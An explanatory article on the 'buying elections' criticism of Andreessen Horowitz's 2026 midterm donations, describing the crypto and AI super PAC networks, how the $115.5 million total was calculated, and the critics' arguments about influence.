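# The "buying elections" criticism of Andreessen Horowitz's spending on the 2026 US midterms

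## How a venture capital firm became the largest disclosed midterm donor

Andreessen Horowitz (a16z) is a Silicon Valley venture capital firm with large investments in artificial intelligence (AI) and cryptocurrency. By the spring of 2026 the firm and its two founders had given more than $115 million to influence US federal elections, most of it through two political networks that back candidates friendly to those industries. On 13 May Semafor cited a New York Times finding that this made them the largest donors so far in that year's midterms, the elections held halfway through a president's term for the whole House of Representatives and about a third of the Senate. Critics, including the television host Joe Scarborough, said that technology and crypto money was "buying elections". How accurate that charge is depends on where the money went, what it achieved, and how the Times calculated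 the figure.

### The firm and its stake in the rules

Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz founded the firm in 2009. Andreessen was already well known for co-creating Mosaic, an early web browser, and co-founding Netscape, according to Latin Times' report on the donations. A venture capital firm collects money from outside investors, such as pension funds and university endowments, and buys shares in young companies. Most of those companies return little, so the profit comes from the few that grow very large. The firm keeps a share of that profit and also charges a yearly fee. Andreessen Horowitz now manages over $100 billion, and Engadget's *Andreessen Horowitz is the midterm elections' biggest donor* lists Meta, Lyft and Airbnb among the companies it has backed.

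A law that shrinks the market for a company also lowers the value of Andreessen Horowitz's shares in it. Americans for Financial Reform, a group that campaigns for tighter financial rules, says the firm's holdings include OpenAI, the crypto exchange Coinbase, the crypto payments company Ripple and the trading platform Uniswap. The central legal question for the crypto companies has been whether the tokens they issue or trade are securities, like shares, which would put them under the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). The SEC sued Coinbase on the theory that such tokens are securities, but dropped the case after President Trump returned to office.

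The dispute over AI is mostly about state regulation. Several states have passed or proposed their own rules, and the industry argues that this patchwork could slow its work, as Bloomberg Government's *Andreessen, Horowitz Boost AI Super PAC to Over $50 Million* (2026) reported. The industry wants a single national standard that overrides state law, which lawyers call preemption.

Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (2026) treats the donations as a straightforward attempt to secure favourable policy for an industry that expects enormous profits. The Center wants stricter limits on political money, so its view is unsurprising, but the donors have been open about the aim. In the press release that launched their AI network, quoted by The Argument, they promised to support candidates "aligned with the pro-AI agenda" and to oppose those who were not. The two sides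 disagree about whether that agenda also serves the public.

### Super PACs, dark money and disclosure

US law capped what a person could give a candidate this cycle at $3,500 per election, according to *The billionaires who spent, won and lost the most at the midterms* (Cameron, 2026). Primary and general elections count separately, so a donor could give one candidate $7,000. Contributions to candidates under these limits could not add up to $115 million.

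The large sums go to super PACs. A PAC, or political action committee, raises money to influence elections. Under court rulings from 2010, a super PAC is a PAC that may take contributions of any size, from companies as well as people, but may not give money to candidates or coordinate its spending with them. It can buy its own advertisements, mailings and canvassing that urge a vote for or against a candidate, and the legal name for that spending is an independent expenditure.

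Super PACs must name their donors to the Federal Election Commission (FEC) in reports filed monthly or quarterly for most of an election year, but they must report large independent expenditures within a day or two. The public therefore often learns that a committee is attacking a candidate well before it learns who paid for the committee's latest spending. The last reports before the November 2026 election covered only the period through 14 October.

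Dark money groups, usually nonprofits organised under section 501(c)(4) of the tax code, may spend on politics without publishing a list of donors. They can also give to a super PAC, which then reports the nonprofit as its donor without revealing whose money it was. Careful accounts therefore call Andreessen Horowitz the largest *disclosed* or *known* donor, since someone may have given more in secret.

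Totals can also count the same money more than once, because one super PAC can pass money to another. A sum that moves from a company to a lead committee, then to an affiliate, then to a television station shows up at each step. Molly White, in *Tech Influence Watch*, an online tracker of crypto and AI money, counted $526.6 million in contributions from the two industries by October 2026, $352.2 million held in committee accounts, and $182.6 million spent directly on federal races. She warns readers not to add the three figures together because they partly overlap.

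### Fairshake, the crypto network

The firm's political spending on this scale began with crypto. Fairshake, the industry's super PAC, registered with the FEC on 23 March 2023, according to Legis1. Four months earlier, the exchange FTX had collapsed, wrecking the reputations in Washington of both the industry and FTX's founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, who had been a major political donor. Coinbase, Ripple and Andreessen Horowitz have supplied most of Fairshake's money. Fortune (2024) reported that Andreessen Horowitz contributed $25 million in May 2024, a day after Ripple announced the same amount, and that the Fairshake network's total passed $100 million.

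Fairshake works through three committees. The lead committee, also called Fairshake, raises money and spends some of it. Defend American Jobs supports Republicans, and Protect Progress supports Democrats. This division is useful because voters in either party's primary who look up an advertisement's sponsor find a committee that backs only their party, though the same donors fund both. By White's October count, Protect Progress had spent $25.6 million in the 2026 cycle and the lead committee had spent $19 million.

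Candidates who oppose the crypto industry's positions can expect Fairshake to run advertisements against them, or for their opponents, in both the primary and the general election. In 2024 it spent $10 million against Katie Porter, a Democrat who lost a Senate primary in California, and joined the campaign that unseated Senator Sherrod Brown of Ohio, a crypto sceptic. Whether or not the money decided those races, the network came out of 2024 with a reputation for winning. According to Axios' *Leading crypto PAC has already raised $193M for 2026* (2026), it began the midterm year with nearly $60 million more in cash than it had spent in the whole previous cycle. Its cash included new gifts of $25 million each from Coinbase and Ripple and $24 million from Andreessen Horowitz.

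### Leading the Future, the AI network

In August 2025 the firm helped launch a second network, Leading the Future, on the same plan. Fortune (2025) reported that the new network hoped to repeat Fairshake's success, and the two share a strategist, Josh Vlasto, who had earlier worked for the Democrats Chuck Schumer and Andrew Cuomo. Leading the Future supports candidates who favour light regulation of AI. According to *Leading the Future*, a profile in White's newsletter Citation Needed, the network's chief legislative goal is a single federal framework that would override stronger state rules.

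Its structure copies Fairshake's almost exactly:

- Leading the Future is the lead committee, which takes in the large gifts and hands money down.
- American Mission spends on Republican candidates.
- Think Big spends on Democratic candidates.
- Building the Future, a late addition, began running advertisements in mid-October 2026 for candidates who support data centres.
- Build American AI is a 501(c)(4) nonprofit that runs issue campaigns and does not have to name its donors.

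The lead committee raised $75.1 million over the cycle, according to Citation Needed. Andreessen Horowitz and its founders gave $50 million of that, in two instalments of $25 million in August 2025 and February 2026. The rest came from Greg Brockman, the president of OpenAI, and his wife Anna, who gave $25 million between them, and from the AI search company Perplexity, which gave $100,000. Nearly all the money therefore came from one venture capital firm, its founders and one couple, although the committee described itself at its launch as a coalition of AI companies and innovators. Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026) reported that the firm and its founders gave all the money the committee raised in the first quarter of 2026.

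The lead committee received the first $25 million on 22 August 2025 but had bought no campaign advertising by the end of that year. It sent $5 million to each of two affiliates, American Mission and Think Big, on 15 December and again on 24 February 2026, according to Transformer's *AI Campaign Finance Tracker*. Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms* (2026) reports that each affiliate received another $10 million in the second quarter. The affiliates then bought the advertising. Think Big's largest target was Alex Bores, a New York state legislator who supports curbs on AI and was running for Congress in Manhattan. Think Big spent $8.2 million to oppose him, more than a fifth of everything the network spent on federal races. Its advertisements showed the name Think Big on screen, so a voter would have needed two further steps through FEC records to trace the money to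 Andreessen and Horowitz.

In April 2026 Leading the Future said that it and its affiliated groups had raised more than $140 million, but by late October the network's super PACs had reported only $80.8 million. Pledges or gifts to Build American AI might explain the difference, but nobody outside the network can tell which. The crypto super PACs have made similar announcements. White noted that they claimed $100 million in commitments on top of the $221 million they then had in the bank. Announced totals like these should be listed separately from the amounts reported in filings.

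White found 24 races in which both crypto and AI super PACs had spent money, $72.8 million in all. The most common pairing was Defend American Jobs with American Mission. Leading the Future has a rival, Public First, which supports stronger AI rules. Public First's network centres on a nonprofit that received $20 million from the AI company Anthropic and has three super PACs tied to it.

### How the Times reached $115.5 million

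The Times analysis put the firm and its founders at $115.5 million. They had given about $63 million in the 2024 cycle. The next largest donors were George Soros, the financier who backs Democrats, with $102.9 million; Elon Musk, the head of Tesla and SpaceX, with $85 million; and Jeff Yass, a Wall Street trader who backs Republicans, with $81.8 million. This ranking was correct by the Times's method in mid-May, when the available filings ran to the end of March, but it later changed. Musk's total had reached about $445 million by the election.

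That method treats a company and two people as one donor, which affects the ranking. If the total were split evenly, each founder would have less than $58 million and both would fall behind Yass. But the filings make the grouping hard to avoid. Leading the Future's *Report of Receipts and Disbursements* (2026) lists the August 2025 gift as $25 million from A16Z Capital Management, LLC. Two further entries, labeled "partnership attribution", assign $12.5 million of that same gift to Andreessen and $12.5 million to Horowitz. The committee counted the money only once, since its reported total of $50.1 million for the period is the sum of the company's gift, the Brockmans' $25 million and Perplexity's $100,000. Some news reports credit the gift to the two men and others to the firm. Both are right, but a tally that listed them as separate donors would have to count the money twice or choose between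 them arbitrarily. The Times also combined some other donors with close family or business ties, according to a repost of its August list, RecentlyHeard's *Meet The Megadonors Who Have Poured $1.2 Billion Into The Midterms* (2026).

Common Dreams, a progressive news site, quoted the Times's breakdown of the total. The last line before the total is the amount left after subtracting the other lines from it.

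| Recipient | What it is | Amount |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Leading the Future | AI super PAC network | $50 million |
| Fairshake | Crypto super PAC network | $47.5 million |
| MAGA Inc. | Main super PAC supporting President Trump | $12 million |
| Republican National Committee | National body of the Republican Party | about $0.9 million |
| Everything else | Other committees and candidates | about $5.1 million |
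| Total | | $115.5 million |

About 84 percent of the money went to the two industry networks, which support candidates of both parties. Half of the MAGA Inc. money arrived in March 2026. An earlier $3 million came from Andreessen in the spring of 2025, according to the Revolving Door Project, a group that tracks corporate influence on government. The Republican National Committee's share came from a trust linked to Andreessen, also in March 2026.

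The best guide to the remaining $5 million is White's tracker under its earlier name, Follow the Crypto, which itemised gifts from the firm and its staff as of April 2026. The biggest is $1.75 million to the super PAC that supports Senate Republicans. The parties' congressional campaign committees come next, with about $480,000 for the Senate Republicans' committee and $189,000 for the Senate Democrats'. The rest consists of many smaller gifts to individual politicians, often of exactly $7,000, the legal maximum for a primary and general election combined. Republican recipients include Mike Johnson, the speaker of the House, and the chairmen of the House committees on financial services and on energy and commerce, where much crypto and AI law begins. Democratic recipients include Katherine Clark and Pete Aguilar, two of the party's leaders in the House, and Ro Khanna, who has since called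 for taxes on AI agents.

These smaller items total a little over $5 million, close to the gap in the Times's sum. The match is inexact because the tracker also includes other partners at the firm, whom the Times left out. The tracker also lists only $6 million for MAGA Inc. and $123,900 for the Republican National Committee, most likely because it did not yet include the March gifts.

The choice of starting date affected the total more than any of this. The Times counted the Fairshake money from Election Day 2024. Coinlive, a crypto news site summarising the analysis, noted that the firm put more than $23 million into crypto super PACs on 6 November 2024, the day after the election. That money and the $24 million that Axios reported in January 2026 add up to roughly the $47.5 million in the table. The firm therefore made about a fifth of the spending counted towards the midterms before Trump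 took office for his second term.

The FEC's two-year reporting period begins on 1 January. Counting on that calendar would put the November gift in the 2024 cycle and reduce the firm's midterm total in May to about $92 million, which is less than Soros's $102.9 million unless Soros also gave heavily in the last weeks of 2024. The firm's giving would then have risen from about $86 million to $92 million between the two cycles, rather than from $63 million to $115.5 million, with seven months of the second cycle still to run. This assumes the $63 million does not already include the November gift. The Times's choice to count the gift toward the midterms is defensible, since money given the day after an election can only be meant for a later one. But the gift was nearly twice the firm's $12.6 million lead over Soros in May.

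## What Joe Scarborough and others said in May 2026

On Tuesday 19 May 2026, voters in Alabama, Kentucky, Pennsylvania and other states chose party nominees for the November elections. Joe Scarborough discussed the money spent on those primaries the next morning on "Morning Joe", the weekday talk show he hosts on the cable news channel MS NOW (formerly MSNBC). The Times had published its ranking about a week earlier.

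Scarborough represented a Florida district in the House as a Republican from 1995 to 2001. He left the party in 2017, accusing Republicans of abandoning their fiscal principles, according to the news agency AP. He was already a fierce critic of President Trump by then, so his complaint in May 2026 partly continued his earlier criticism and extended it to Trump's new allies.

### The claims in the "Morning Joe" segment

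The remarks, as reported in TheWrap's *‘Morning Joe’ Warns America’s New ‘Political Infrastructure’ Is AI Tech Bros* (2026), contain five claims that anyone can test against filings and election results:

- Andreessen Horowitz are "the largest contributors in American politics".
- They are "piling all their money toward MAGA candidates", meaning candidates loyal to Trump.
- Crypto money put one of "three unknowns" ahead in Alabama's Senate primary.
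- The donors did this "quietly".
- AI and crypto donors make up "the new political infrastructure", and they are "buying elections".

The first of these goes further than the Times's finding that the firm and its founders were the largest disclosed donors to a single election cycle. Musk later overtook them.

The claim about MAGA candidates conflicts with the Times's own breakdown, in which most of the money went to two networks that support both parties. Scarborough said "right now", so he may have meant only that spring's primaries, but the biggest outside spender in House primaries was Protect Progress, the Democratic arm of Fairshake. It had put $15.8 million into nearly a dozen Democratic contests by 28 May, according to Axios' *How AI, crypto and AIPAC are ending political careers* (2026).

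Alabama fits his description better. He was referring to Barry Moore, a member of the House Freedom Caucus, a bloc of hard-line conservatives. Defend American Jobs, Fairshake's Republican arm, spent $5 million on a five-week advertising campaign for Moore. Moore finished first without a majority, then won a runoff in June and the seat in November. He was already a congressman, so "unknown" is an odd word for him, though voters outside his district may not have heard of him.

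Scarborough attributed Moore's lead to the crypto money. But the campaign's main advertisement publicized Trump's endorsement of Moore, which could have won many votes by itself in a Republican primary. The money may have mattered mostly because it made more voters aware of the endorsement. The primary result alone doesn't show how much each contributed.

Fairshake announced the campaign publicly in a news release, saying that Moore would help "make America the crypto capital". Local press coverage included Alabama Daily News' *Crypto super PAC pumps $5M into GOP primary to support Moore* and Yellowhammer News' *Crypto super PAC affiliate drops $5 million on Barry Moore*. "Quietly" is a fairer word for what viewers saw, an advertisement about Trump from a committee with "jobs" in its name.

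Scarborough also invited viewers to "scan who contributed last night". Anyone who did so would have found that much of the night's biggest money came from elsewhere:

- In Alabama, the group that spent most on that day's elections was a sports-gambling super PAC backed by DraftKings and FanDuel. It put more than $9.3 million into Republican primaries for state-level offices, as Bloomberg Government's *DraftKings, FanDuel Amass Pro-Gambling Wins in Alabama Primary* (2026) reported.
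- In Kentucky, pro-Israel groups spent more than $15 million to defeat Representative Thomas Massie, a Republican whom Trump also wanted out. That figure comes from The Intercept's *AIPAC, AI, Crypto and Gambling Are Hiding Their Big Election Spends* (2026).
- In Pennsylvania, a super PAC called Lead Left, which reportedly had Republican ties, attacked two Democrats as insufficiently progressive.

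So industry and advocacy groups with no connection to Andreessen Horowitz were using the same methods on the same night. This weakens the claim that tech donors had created something new, but it supports a broader worry about super PACs.

### AI and crypto as one bloc

Scarborough spoke of "AI, tech bros" and "crypto kings" as if they were a single group. Andreessen Horowitz is a main funder of both industries' political networks, so there is some basis for grouping them. But Scarborough's Alabama example involved only crypto money, and the two industries want different laws.

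The "tech bros" also backed opposing sides that month in the Democratic primary in Manhattan, the most prominent AI race of the year. By 21 May, Leading the Future's affiliate Think Big had spent nearly $3.3 million attacking Alex Bores, a state legislator who supports curbs on AI. A new super PAC, You Can Push Back, planned to spend $3.5 million supporting him. Its money came from Chris Larsen, a co-founder of Ripple, which provides much of Fairshake's funding. A third committee, from the network that Anthropic helped to fund, had spent $2.3 million supporting Bores. These figures come from David Moore's article in The Nation, *Crypto and AI-Funded Super PACs Are Metastasizing* (2026).

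### How the press treated the ranking

Early coverage mostly repeated the Times figures. Engadget went further and judged that the spending "is paying off". It cited Andreessen's appointment in March to the president's council of science and technology advisers and the administration's friendliness to the firm's crypto and AI investments, but conceded that donations alone could not explain those decisions.

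Semafor set the ranking beside a new Gallup survey, which found that 70 percent of Americans opposed having a data centre in their area. AI depends on these large computing facilities, and some politicians were campaigning against them. The survey result raises an awkward question for the donors about why a candidate would want help from an industry whose buildings most voters do not want nearby.

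Matt Sledge covers the crypto, AI and gambling lobbies for The Intercept. On its podcast, recorded the same Wednesday morning as Scarborough's show, he said that voters dislike these industries or merely put up with them, so the super PACs run advertisements on unrelated subjects. He said the candidates who win know who paid, and other politicians decide to avoid drawing attention to themselves. He also said that Andreessen Horowitz invests in industries that are highly regulated or ought to be, and that it had "recognized an opportunity to have their friends set the rules" while those rules were still undecided.

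This charge is more careful than Scarborough's because it requires only that politicians remember or fear the money, not that the money decided many races. The Intercept's *Who's Spending in Your Congressional Election?* (2026), published two days earlier, gave a possible example. Sherrod Brown, the crypto sceptic whom Fairshake helped to unseat in 2024, was running for the Senate again and saying much less about crypto. He may have had other reasons for saying less.

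The same article, a guide to political front groups, distinguished two practices that critics often treat as one. A "pop-up" super PAC forms so late in a campaign that it need not name its donors until after the vote. Groups tied to the American Israel Public Affairs Committee (AIPAC), the main pro-Israel lobby, used several of these in the Illinois primaries in March. The crypto and AI networks keep permanent committees, one for each party, and voters can look up their donors. Shanna Ports, a Campaign Legal Center lawyer who used to work in the Federal Election Commission's enforcement division, told The Intercept that these party-specific committees may be less deceptive than pop-ups but are still misleading, because voters are less likely to trust a group that also backs the other party.

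David Moore's article, published the day after the segment, gave the best contemporary support for the phrase "new political infrastructure". He counted more than $321 million raised by 14 federal and state super PACs funded by crypto and AI companies. In the previous midterms, the four outside groups that spent the most were super PACs tied to the parties' leaders in Congress. By the end of March 2026, the industry-funded Fairshake and its affiliates held $170.4 million in cash, slightly more than the $166.4 million held by the main super PAC for Senate Republicans.

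Moore also interviewed Daniel Weiner of the Brennan Center, a legal institute that favours tighter campaign finance rules. Weiner blamed "the lack of any real limits" for the opening these industries had found. He was harshest about MAGA Inc., which had $347.8 million on hand, about twice Fairshake's reserve. He called the idea that it is separate from Trump "purely a legal fiction" and said this made the group a route to access and influence. If Weiner is right, the $12 million the firm and its founders gave to MAGA Inc. deserves more suspicion per dollar than the far larger sums they gave to the two industry networks.

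Kara Swisher, a journalist who has covered Silicon Valley for decades, made a similar point more bluntly on 28 May in the Bulwark podcast episode *Kara Swisher* (2026). She called Trump's presidency "coin operated" and said technology billionaires who once disdained politics had discovered how cheap it was, since a $100 million PAC is a small expense to them if politicians then do what they want.

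Swisher also mocked Andreessen directly. The investor Kevin O'Leary had blamed hidden donors for local opposition to a data centre he was building, and Swisher said Andreessen had called this "concerning". She asked why someone so concerned had put together a hundred-million-dollar AI fund. She objected that these donors regard their own political money as legitimate and their opponents' money as a conspiracy. In June John O'Farrell, a former partner at the firm, added his own criticism in the New York Times essay *I was a V.C. Partner. We Can’t Let Silicon Valley Buy Democracy*.

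### Politicians, candidates and the right

Elected officials were more guarded. Axios asked several people about the primary money on 28 and 29 May, after finding that eight of the twelve biggest outside spenders in House primaries were groups tied to crypto, AI or Israel. Marc Veasey, a Democratic congressman from Texas, said he wanted big money out of politics. He said candidates like to campaign against the PACs that attack them, but "I don't think that many people are ... moved by it". Jared Huffman, a California Democrat, thought AIPAC's spending could backfire. A spokesman for Justice Democrats, a left-wing group that often faces this money, argued that popular candidates and policies would not need hundreds of millions of dollars behind them. None of the three mentioned Andreessen Horowitz in their quoted remarks.

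The primaries so far gave Veasey's view some support. According to Axios, a few progressives had benefited from attacking AIPAC's role in their races, while the candidates preferred by the crypto and AI groups had mostly won. Democratic voters were familiar with AIPAC but not with Think Big or Protect Progress, which made those two groups harder to run against.

One candidate who did speak out about AI money, Nida Allam, criticised spending by the side that wants stricter AI rules. Allam, a county commissioner in North Carolina who supported a moratorium on building data centres, lost a House primary to the incumbent, Valerie Foushee, by 48.2 percent to 49.2 percent. Jobs and Democracy PAC, part of a network that Anthropic helped to fund, had spent $1.6 million for Foushee. Allam told The Intercept that this money and AIPAC's had helped tip the race, and that the network had split itself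 by party to confuse voters. A spokesman for the network's nonprofit replied that its committees made every disclosure the law requires, and that a conversation about transparency should start with Big Tech's spending against regulation. Many things could have changed the outcome of a race decided by one point, so Allam's claim is plausible but impossible to prove. Her criticism also shows that the objection to front groups applies to committees that want stricter AI rules as much as to those that oppose them.

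Some critics on the right had already broken with Trump, including Scarborough and Tim Miller, the former Republican strategist who interviewed Swisher. Miller named AI and crypto donors, along with AIPAC, as the biggest forces in that year's primaries. He accepted that they had a right to spend tens of millions of dollars putting "stooges" into Congress, but said "we're also allowed to notice". He objected to donors who spent that much and then complained about criticism.

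Fairshake also drew the opposite complaint, from the right wing of the crypto industry. Cameron and Tyler Winklevoss, the twins who founded the Gemini exchange, had given millions in bitcoin to a rival super PAC that openly opposes the Democratic Party. The Intercept presented this as a sign that Fairshake did not do enough for Republicans to satisfy some crypto figures. This dispute is hard to reconcile with Scarborough's picture of a firm giving everything to MAGA candidates.

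*The midterm billionaire war as America's oligarchs pick sides* (Mesa, 2026) cited a Politico poll in which 55 percent of Trump voters said billionaires had too much influence, compared with 75 percent of Kamala Harris's voters. In late October, *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reported that AI super PACs had changed tactics in the face of a bipartisan backlash.

### The Rogan interview

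Some of the anger at Andreessen that week was about his comments on AI rather than his donations. On 19 May, the day before Scarborough's remarks, Andreessen appeared on "The Joe Rogan Experience", one of the country's most popular podcasts, and described a future in which a programmer oversees thousands of AI agents. He said a graphic designer who has spent weeks on a design gets annoyed when the client decides the old version was better, whereas a bot will cheerfully try a dozen more times. He added that the bot never gets drunk or sick and "never files HR complaints".

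Ro Khanna, the Democratic congressman whose district includes part of Silicon Valley, responded to the interview by saying that Washington should "tax agentic AI more than workers". James Lindsay, a conservative commentator, said he was "really sick of anti-human tech weirdos leading anything". Both were objecting to Andreessen's attitude to workers, not to his firm's political spending. But Common Dreams reported the backlash in an article that also gave the $115 million donation figure, so readers could easily have taken the whole reaction as a response to both the interview and the donations. The article cited Lindsay as evidence that the right was starting to worry about the influence of tech oligarchs.

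## The case that the money corrupts elections

Critics of Andreessen Horowitz's political spending use the word "buying" for four things. A donor can pay for advertising that changes how people vote. A donor can choose who runs, since a candidate without financial backing may never mount a serious campaign. A donor can frighten legislators into leaving a subject alone. And a donor can buy access, meaning meetings with officials that most people could never get. Donors could fail at one of these and succeed at another, so evidence that refutes Scarborough may not refute another critic.

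### Which critic means what

Scarborough meant votes. His evidence, as TheWrap reported it, was that the Alabama candidate with crypto money behind him finished first.

Usamah Andrabi, the communications director of Justice Democrats, is more concerned with who gets to run. In *AI Is the New AIPAC* (2026), he argued that AI super PACs were "electing the weakest Democrats in the bluest seats", where the Democratic primary effectively picks the representative. His main example was Valerie Foushee's narrow win over Nida Allam in North Carolina. Hakeem Jeffries, the Democrats' leader in the House, had put Foushee on a party commission on AI regulation. A super PAC from the network that Anthropic helped fund then ran advertisements presenting her as a fighter against Trump and his immigration agency. The advertisements didn't mention that Allam wanted a federal ban on new data centres and Foushee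 did not.

Justice Democrats had backed Allam, so Andrabi was writing for the losing side. Foushee was already in Congress, so the money at most protected an incumbent from a challenger. The Campaign Legal Center goes further and says that the presence or absence of a super PAC can decide who is able to mount a viable campaign. This is hard to check, because election results don't show who decided not to run.

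Some critics worry most that the spending frightens legislators. John O'Farrell, a former partner at the firm, made this charge in a New York Times essay, *We Can't Let My Former V.C. Colleagues Buy Off Our Democracy* (2026). Claypool (2026), in *The Rise of Corporate Supremacist Super PACs*, a report for the consumer group Public Citizen, wrote that companies use their financial power to "discipline" lawmakers and candidates. Brendan Fischer of the Campaign Legal Center said in Transformer's *The GOP consultancy at the heart of the industry's AI fight* that a few megadonors were pressuring politicians in both parties to "fall in line".

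Mike Masnick, a technology writer, sees the corruption as a matter of access. His Techdirt article *VC Bros Claimed They Backed Trump To Protect AI* (2026) revisits a July 2024 podcast in which Andreessen and Horowitz explained why they were supporting Trump. They complained that President Biden would not meet them and that Gary Gensler, then head of the SEC, had turned down at least half a dozen requests. Trump, by contrast, had just had them to a three-hour dinner at his golf club in New Jersey, where they went over his platform's promise to repeal Biden's executive order on AI. Masnick concluded that they cared more about being heard than about policy.

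His own quotations complicate this. By Horowitz's account, the two men had already met Biden's chief of staff, national security adviser and commerce secretary. So they had plenty of access under Biden, but not to the two people whose decisions they most wanted to change. The complaint about Gensler was also partly about policy, since his agency was suing crypto companies.

### O'Farrell's argument

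O'Farrell joined the firm in 2010 as the first general partner its founders hired from outside. General partners choose a venture firm's investments and share in its profits. He resigned in May 2025, and reports a year later attributed his departure to political disagreements. In *Andreessen Horowitz Partner Quit Firm*, an article for the news site Futurism, Wilkins treated the resignation as a protest against the AI politics of O'Farrell's colleagues. But Leading the Future launched three months after he left, so its campaigns cannot have caused his resignation.

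O'Farrell still has money in the firm's funds, with large positions in AI and crypto. He would lose money if tighter rules hurt those investments, which makes him a more credible critic than most. But he does not report anything from inside the firm about why it gave the money. He infers the motive from how Leading the Future behaves.

AI could help cure cancer, he writes, but it could also create biological dangers and take away the work of millions of people. He argues that a country facing such choices needs an open debate, and legislators informed and independent enough to turn that debate into law. Unions, economists, child safety groups and AI companies have begun the discussion, but he thinks political leadership is missing and that the industry should be encouraging more politicians to learn about the subject.

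He says the crypto industry "successfully neutered efforts to regulate it" by spending tens of millions of dollars in 2024 to defeat some candidates and elect others. Leading the Future copied the method. O'Farrell puts its fundraising at over $125 million, well above the $75.1 million in the lead committee's filings, so his figure probably includes pledges.

O'Farrell's evidence for intimidation is the campaign against Alex Bores, who had co-sponsored a state law on AI and became the network's first target. By June the network had spent $6 million on advertisements that barely mentioned AI. In a January advertisement, it accused Bores of making money by developing technology for Immigration and Customs Enforcement, the federal deportation agency. Bores said this was false. Donors who wanted to win an argument about AI would presumably have run advertisements about it. O'Farrell concludes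 that the network was really warning every other legislator to stay away from AI regulation.

In *Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs*, an investigation for the research group Bellingcat, Koltai (2026) reviewed more than 300 online video campaigns and found that the advertisements often did not mention AI. Leading the Future funded both Think Big, which promoted the Utah Democrat Ben McAdams as someone who had "fought back against MAGA", and American Mission, which promoted the Texas Republican Chris Gober as a "MAGA warrior".

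Koltai found the same practice in the opposing Public First network. Two of its committees ran advertisements in Texas for Carlos De La Cruz, a Republican, and Colin Allred, a Democrat, and changed their stance on Trump to suit the audience. Neither advertisement mentioned AI.

The advertisements are weaker evidence that the spending was meant to intimidate legislators. A consultant who only wanted Bores to lose would also have picked whatever subject hurt him most. AI is unpopular with voters of both parties, so an advertisement in favour of light regulation might well have helped him. Leaving AI out is therefore as consistent with an ordinary attempt to win a primary as with a plan to scare legislators. Distinguishing the two would require looking at what other politicians did afterwards. Transformer reported soon after the first attacks that New York's governor was considering weakening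 Bores's bill, but the timing alone does not show that the attacks were the reason.

O'Farrell also predicts that the spending will fail. He thinks its backers misread a public that already believes the rich have rigged the system and is worried about AI. He expects that once voters learn a few billionaires are paying for these campaigns, candidates who take the help will look beholden to the industry.

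According to a tally on the website of Rep. Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, 25 of the 28 candidates whom Leading the Future backed had won their primaries, one had lost and two had yet to face voters. Bores also lost. Many of the 25 might have won anyway, but the group's support did not visibly hurt them.

O'Farrell judged the public mood more accurately. Sledge found that the AI networks put $50.7 million into the primaries and then cut back sharply. By late October, only 5 percent of their direct spending had gone to competitive general-election races. Claypool told Sledge that the companies had "underestimated how much the public despises the data center buildout". Donors who thought their money was welcome would probably have spent more on races that could decide control of Congress.

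O'Farrell's two main claims are in some tension. Legislators fear a super PAC because they think it can beat them. If its candidates start losing because of its support, that fear should fade, and the intimidation he describes would end on its own. He could reply that this will take years and that Congress may write the important AI laws before then. He also expects the backlash to depend on voters finding out who is paying, and he disclosed that he might spend his own money telling them.

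O'Farrell also rejects the spending on the pro-regulation side. Public First had put more than $3 million into supporting Bores by June, and O'Farrell says he understands the impulse but that "huge political spending is toxic to our democracy". He is consistent in objecting to the method whichever policy it serves, but his position leaves a legislator like Bores with no obvious defence. If Public First had followed O'Farrell's advice, Bores would have faced the same attacks with less help.

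O'Farrell would rather see the industry pay for policy institutes, experiments in public services, AI courses for politicians and the public, and an attempt to prove that AI can find a cure for cancer. He insists that the courses be "genuine, rigorous learning" and not promotion. Even so, AI companies would gain a good deal of access to legislators by paying for their courses.

### A few donors and everyone else

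In a case study published on 29 September, the Campaign Legal Center counted more than $180 million in contributions from a very small group of AI companies, executives and investors to super PACs and dark money groups connected to the industry. The donors include Anthropic, Greg Brockman, Andreessen and Horowitz. The Center argues that this much money lets a few donors decide which AI issues candidates have to consider and drown out everyone else.

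According to the Center, the AI industry's spending began with donations to Trump's inaugural committee. Trump had dropped the custom of limiting these donations, and AI companies were among the many businesses that gave. In the Center's account, the industry then received "returns" in the form of influence over policy, turned to Congress, and continues to seek influence after the election through lobbying. The Center compares this with decades of spending by oil and drug companies and does not present it as new.

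The $180 million includes money from donors on opposite sides, since Anthropic's went to Public First's network. Part of the total therefore supports the position of people who favour strict regulation. The Center could answer that these people had no say in how Anthropic spent its money, and that most people can still only watch a debate between two groups of AI donors. That is a reasonable complaint about unequal influence, but it does not support the Center's stronger statement that corporations "tend to get the policies they bought and paid for", which would need evidence that the spending led to the laws donors wanted.

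The Center also cites Gallup's finding that 70 percent of Americans oppose data centres in their area. This shows how far the donors' views are from the public's, but it is weak evidence that the donors have kept the public from being heard. People held these views despite the spending, and according to Sledge, the views were strong enough to make the networks retreat. Better evidence would be a set of districts where candidates stopped talking about data centres after AI money arrived, although their voters still cared.

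### Public Citizen's "corporate supremacist" super PACs

Claypool calls a super PAC "corporate supremacist" if it puts its business backers' interests ahead of either party or any candidate. Such a committee spends in both parties' primaries and will support or attack candidates from either party in November. Fairshake was the model. Leading the Future fits the definition, and so does Win for America, which two sports-betting companies fund.

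By Claypool's count, corporations had given super PACs $517 million for the midterms by the end of March 2026, compared with $461 million in the whole 2024 cycle and $184 million in the 2022 midterms. Crypto, AI, other large technology companies and online betting supplied $294 million of the $517 million. Andreessen Horowitz gave $51.65 million, the most of any corporate donor in those industries. Later filings raised the total to $646 million, according to Public Citizen's *New Report Exposes Unprecedented Corporate Spending in 2026 Midterm Elections* (2026). The main recipients of the additional money were Win for America, MAGA Inc. and Americans for Prosperity, a conservative group associated with the Koch brothers.

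The figures measure what companies gave to committees, which may keep the money for years. They leave out money given to nonprofits that hide their donors and to state-level committees, including the $65 million that Meta put into groups opposing state legislators who favour AI rules. Claypool acknowledges these gaps and says the true total is certainly higher.

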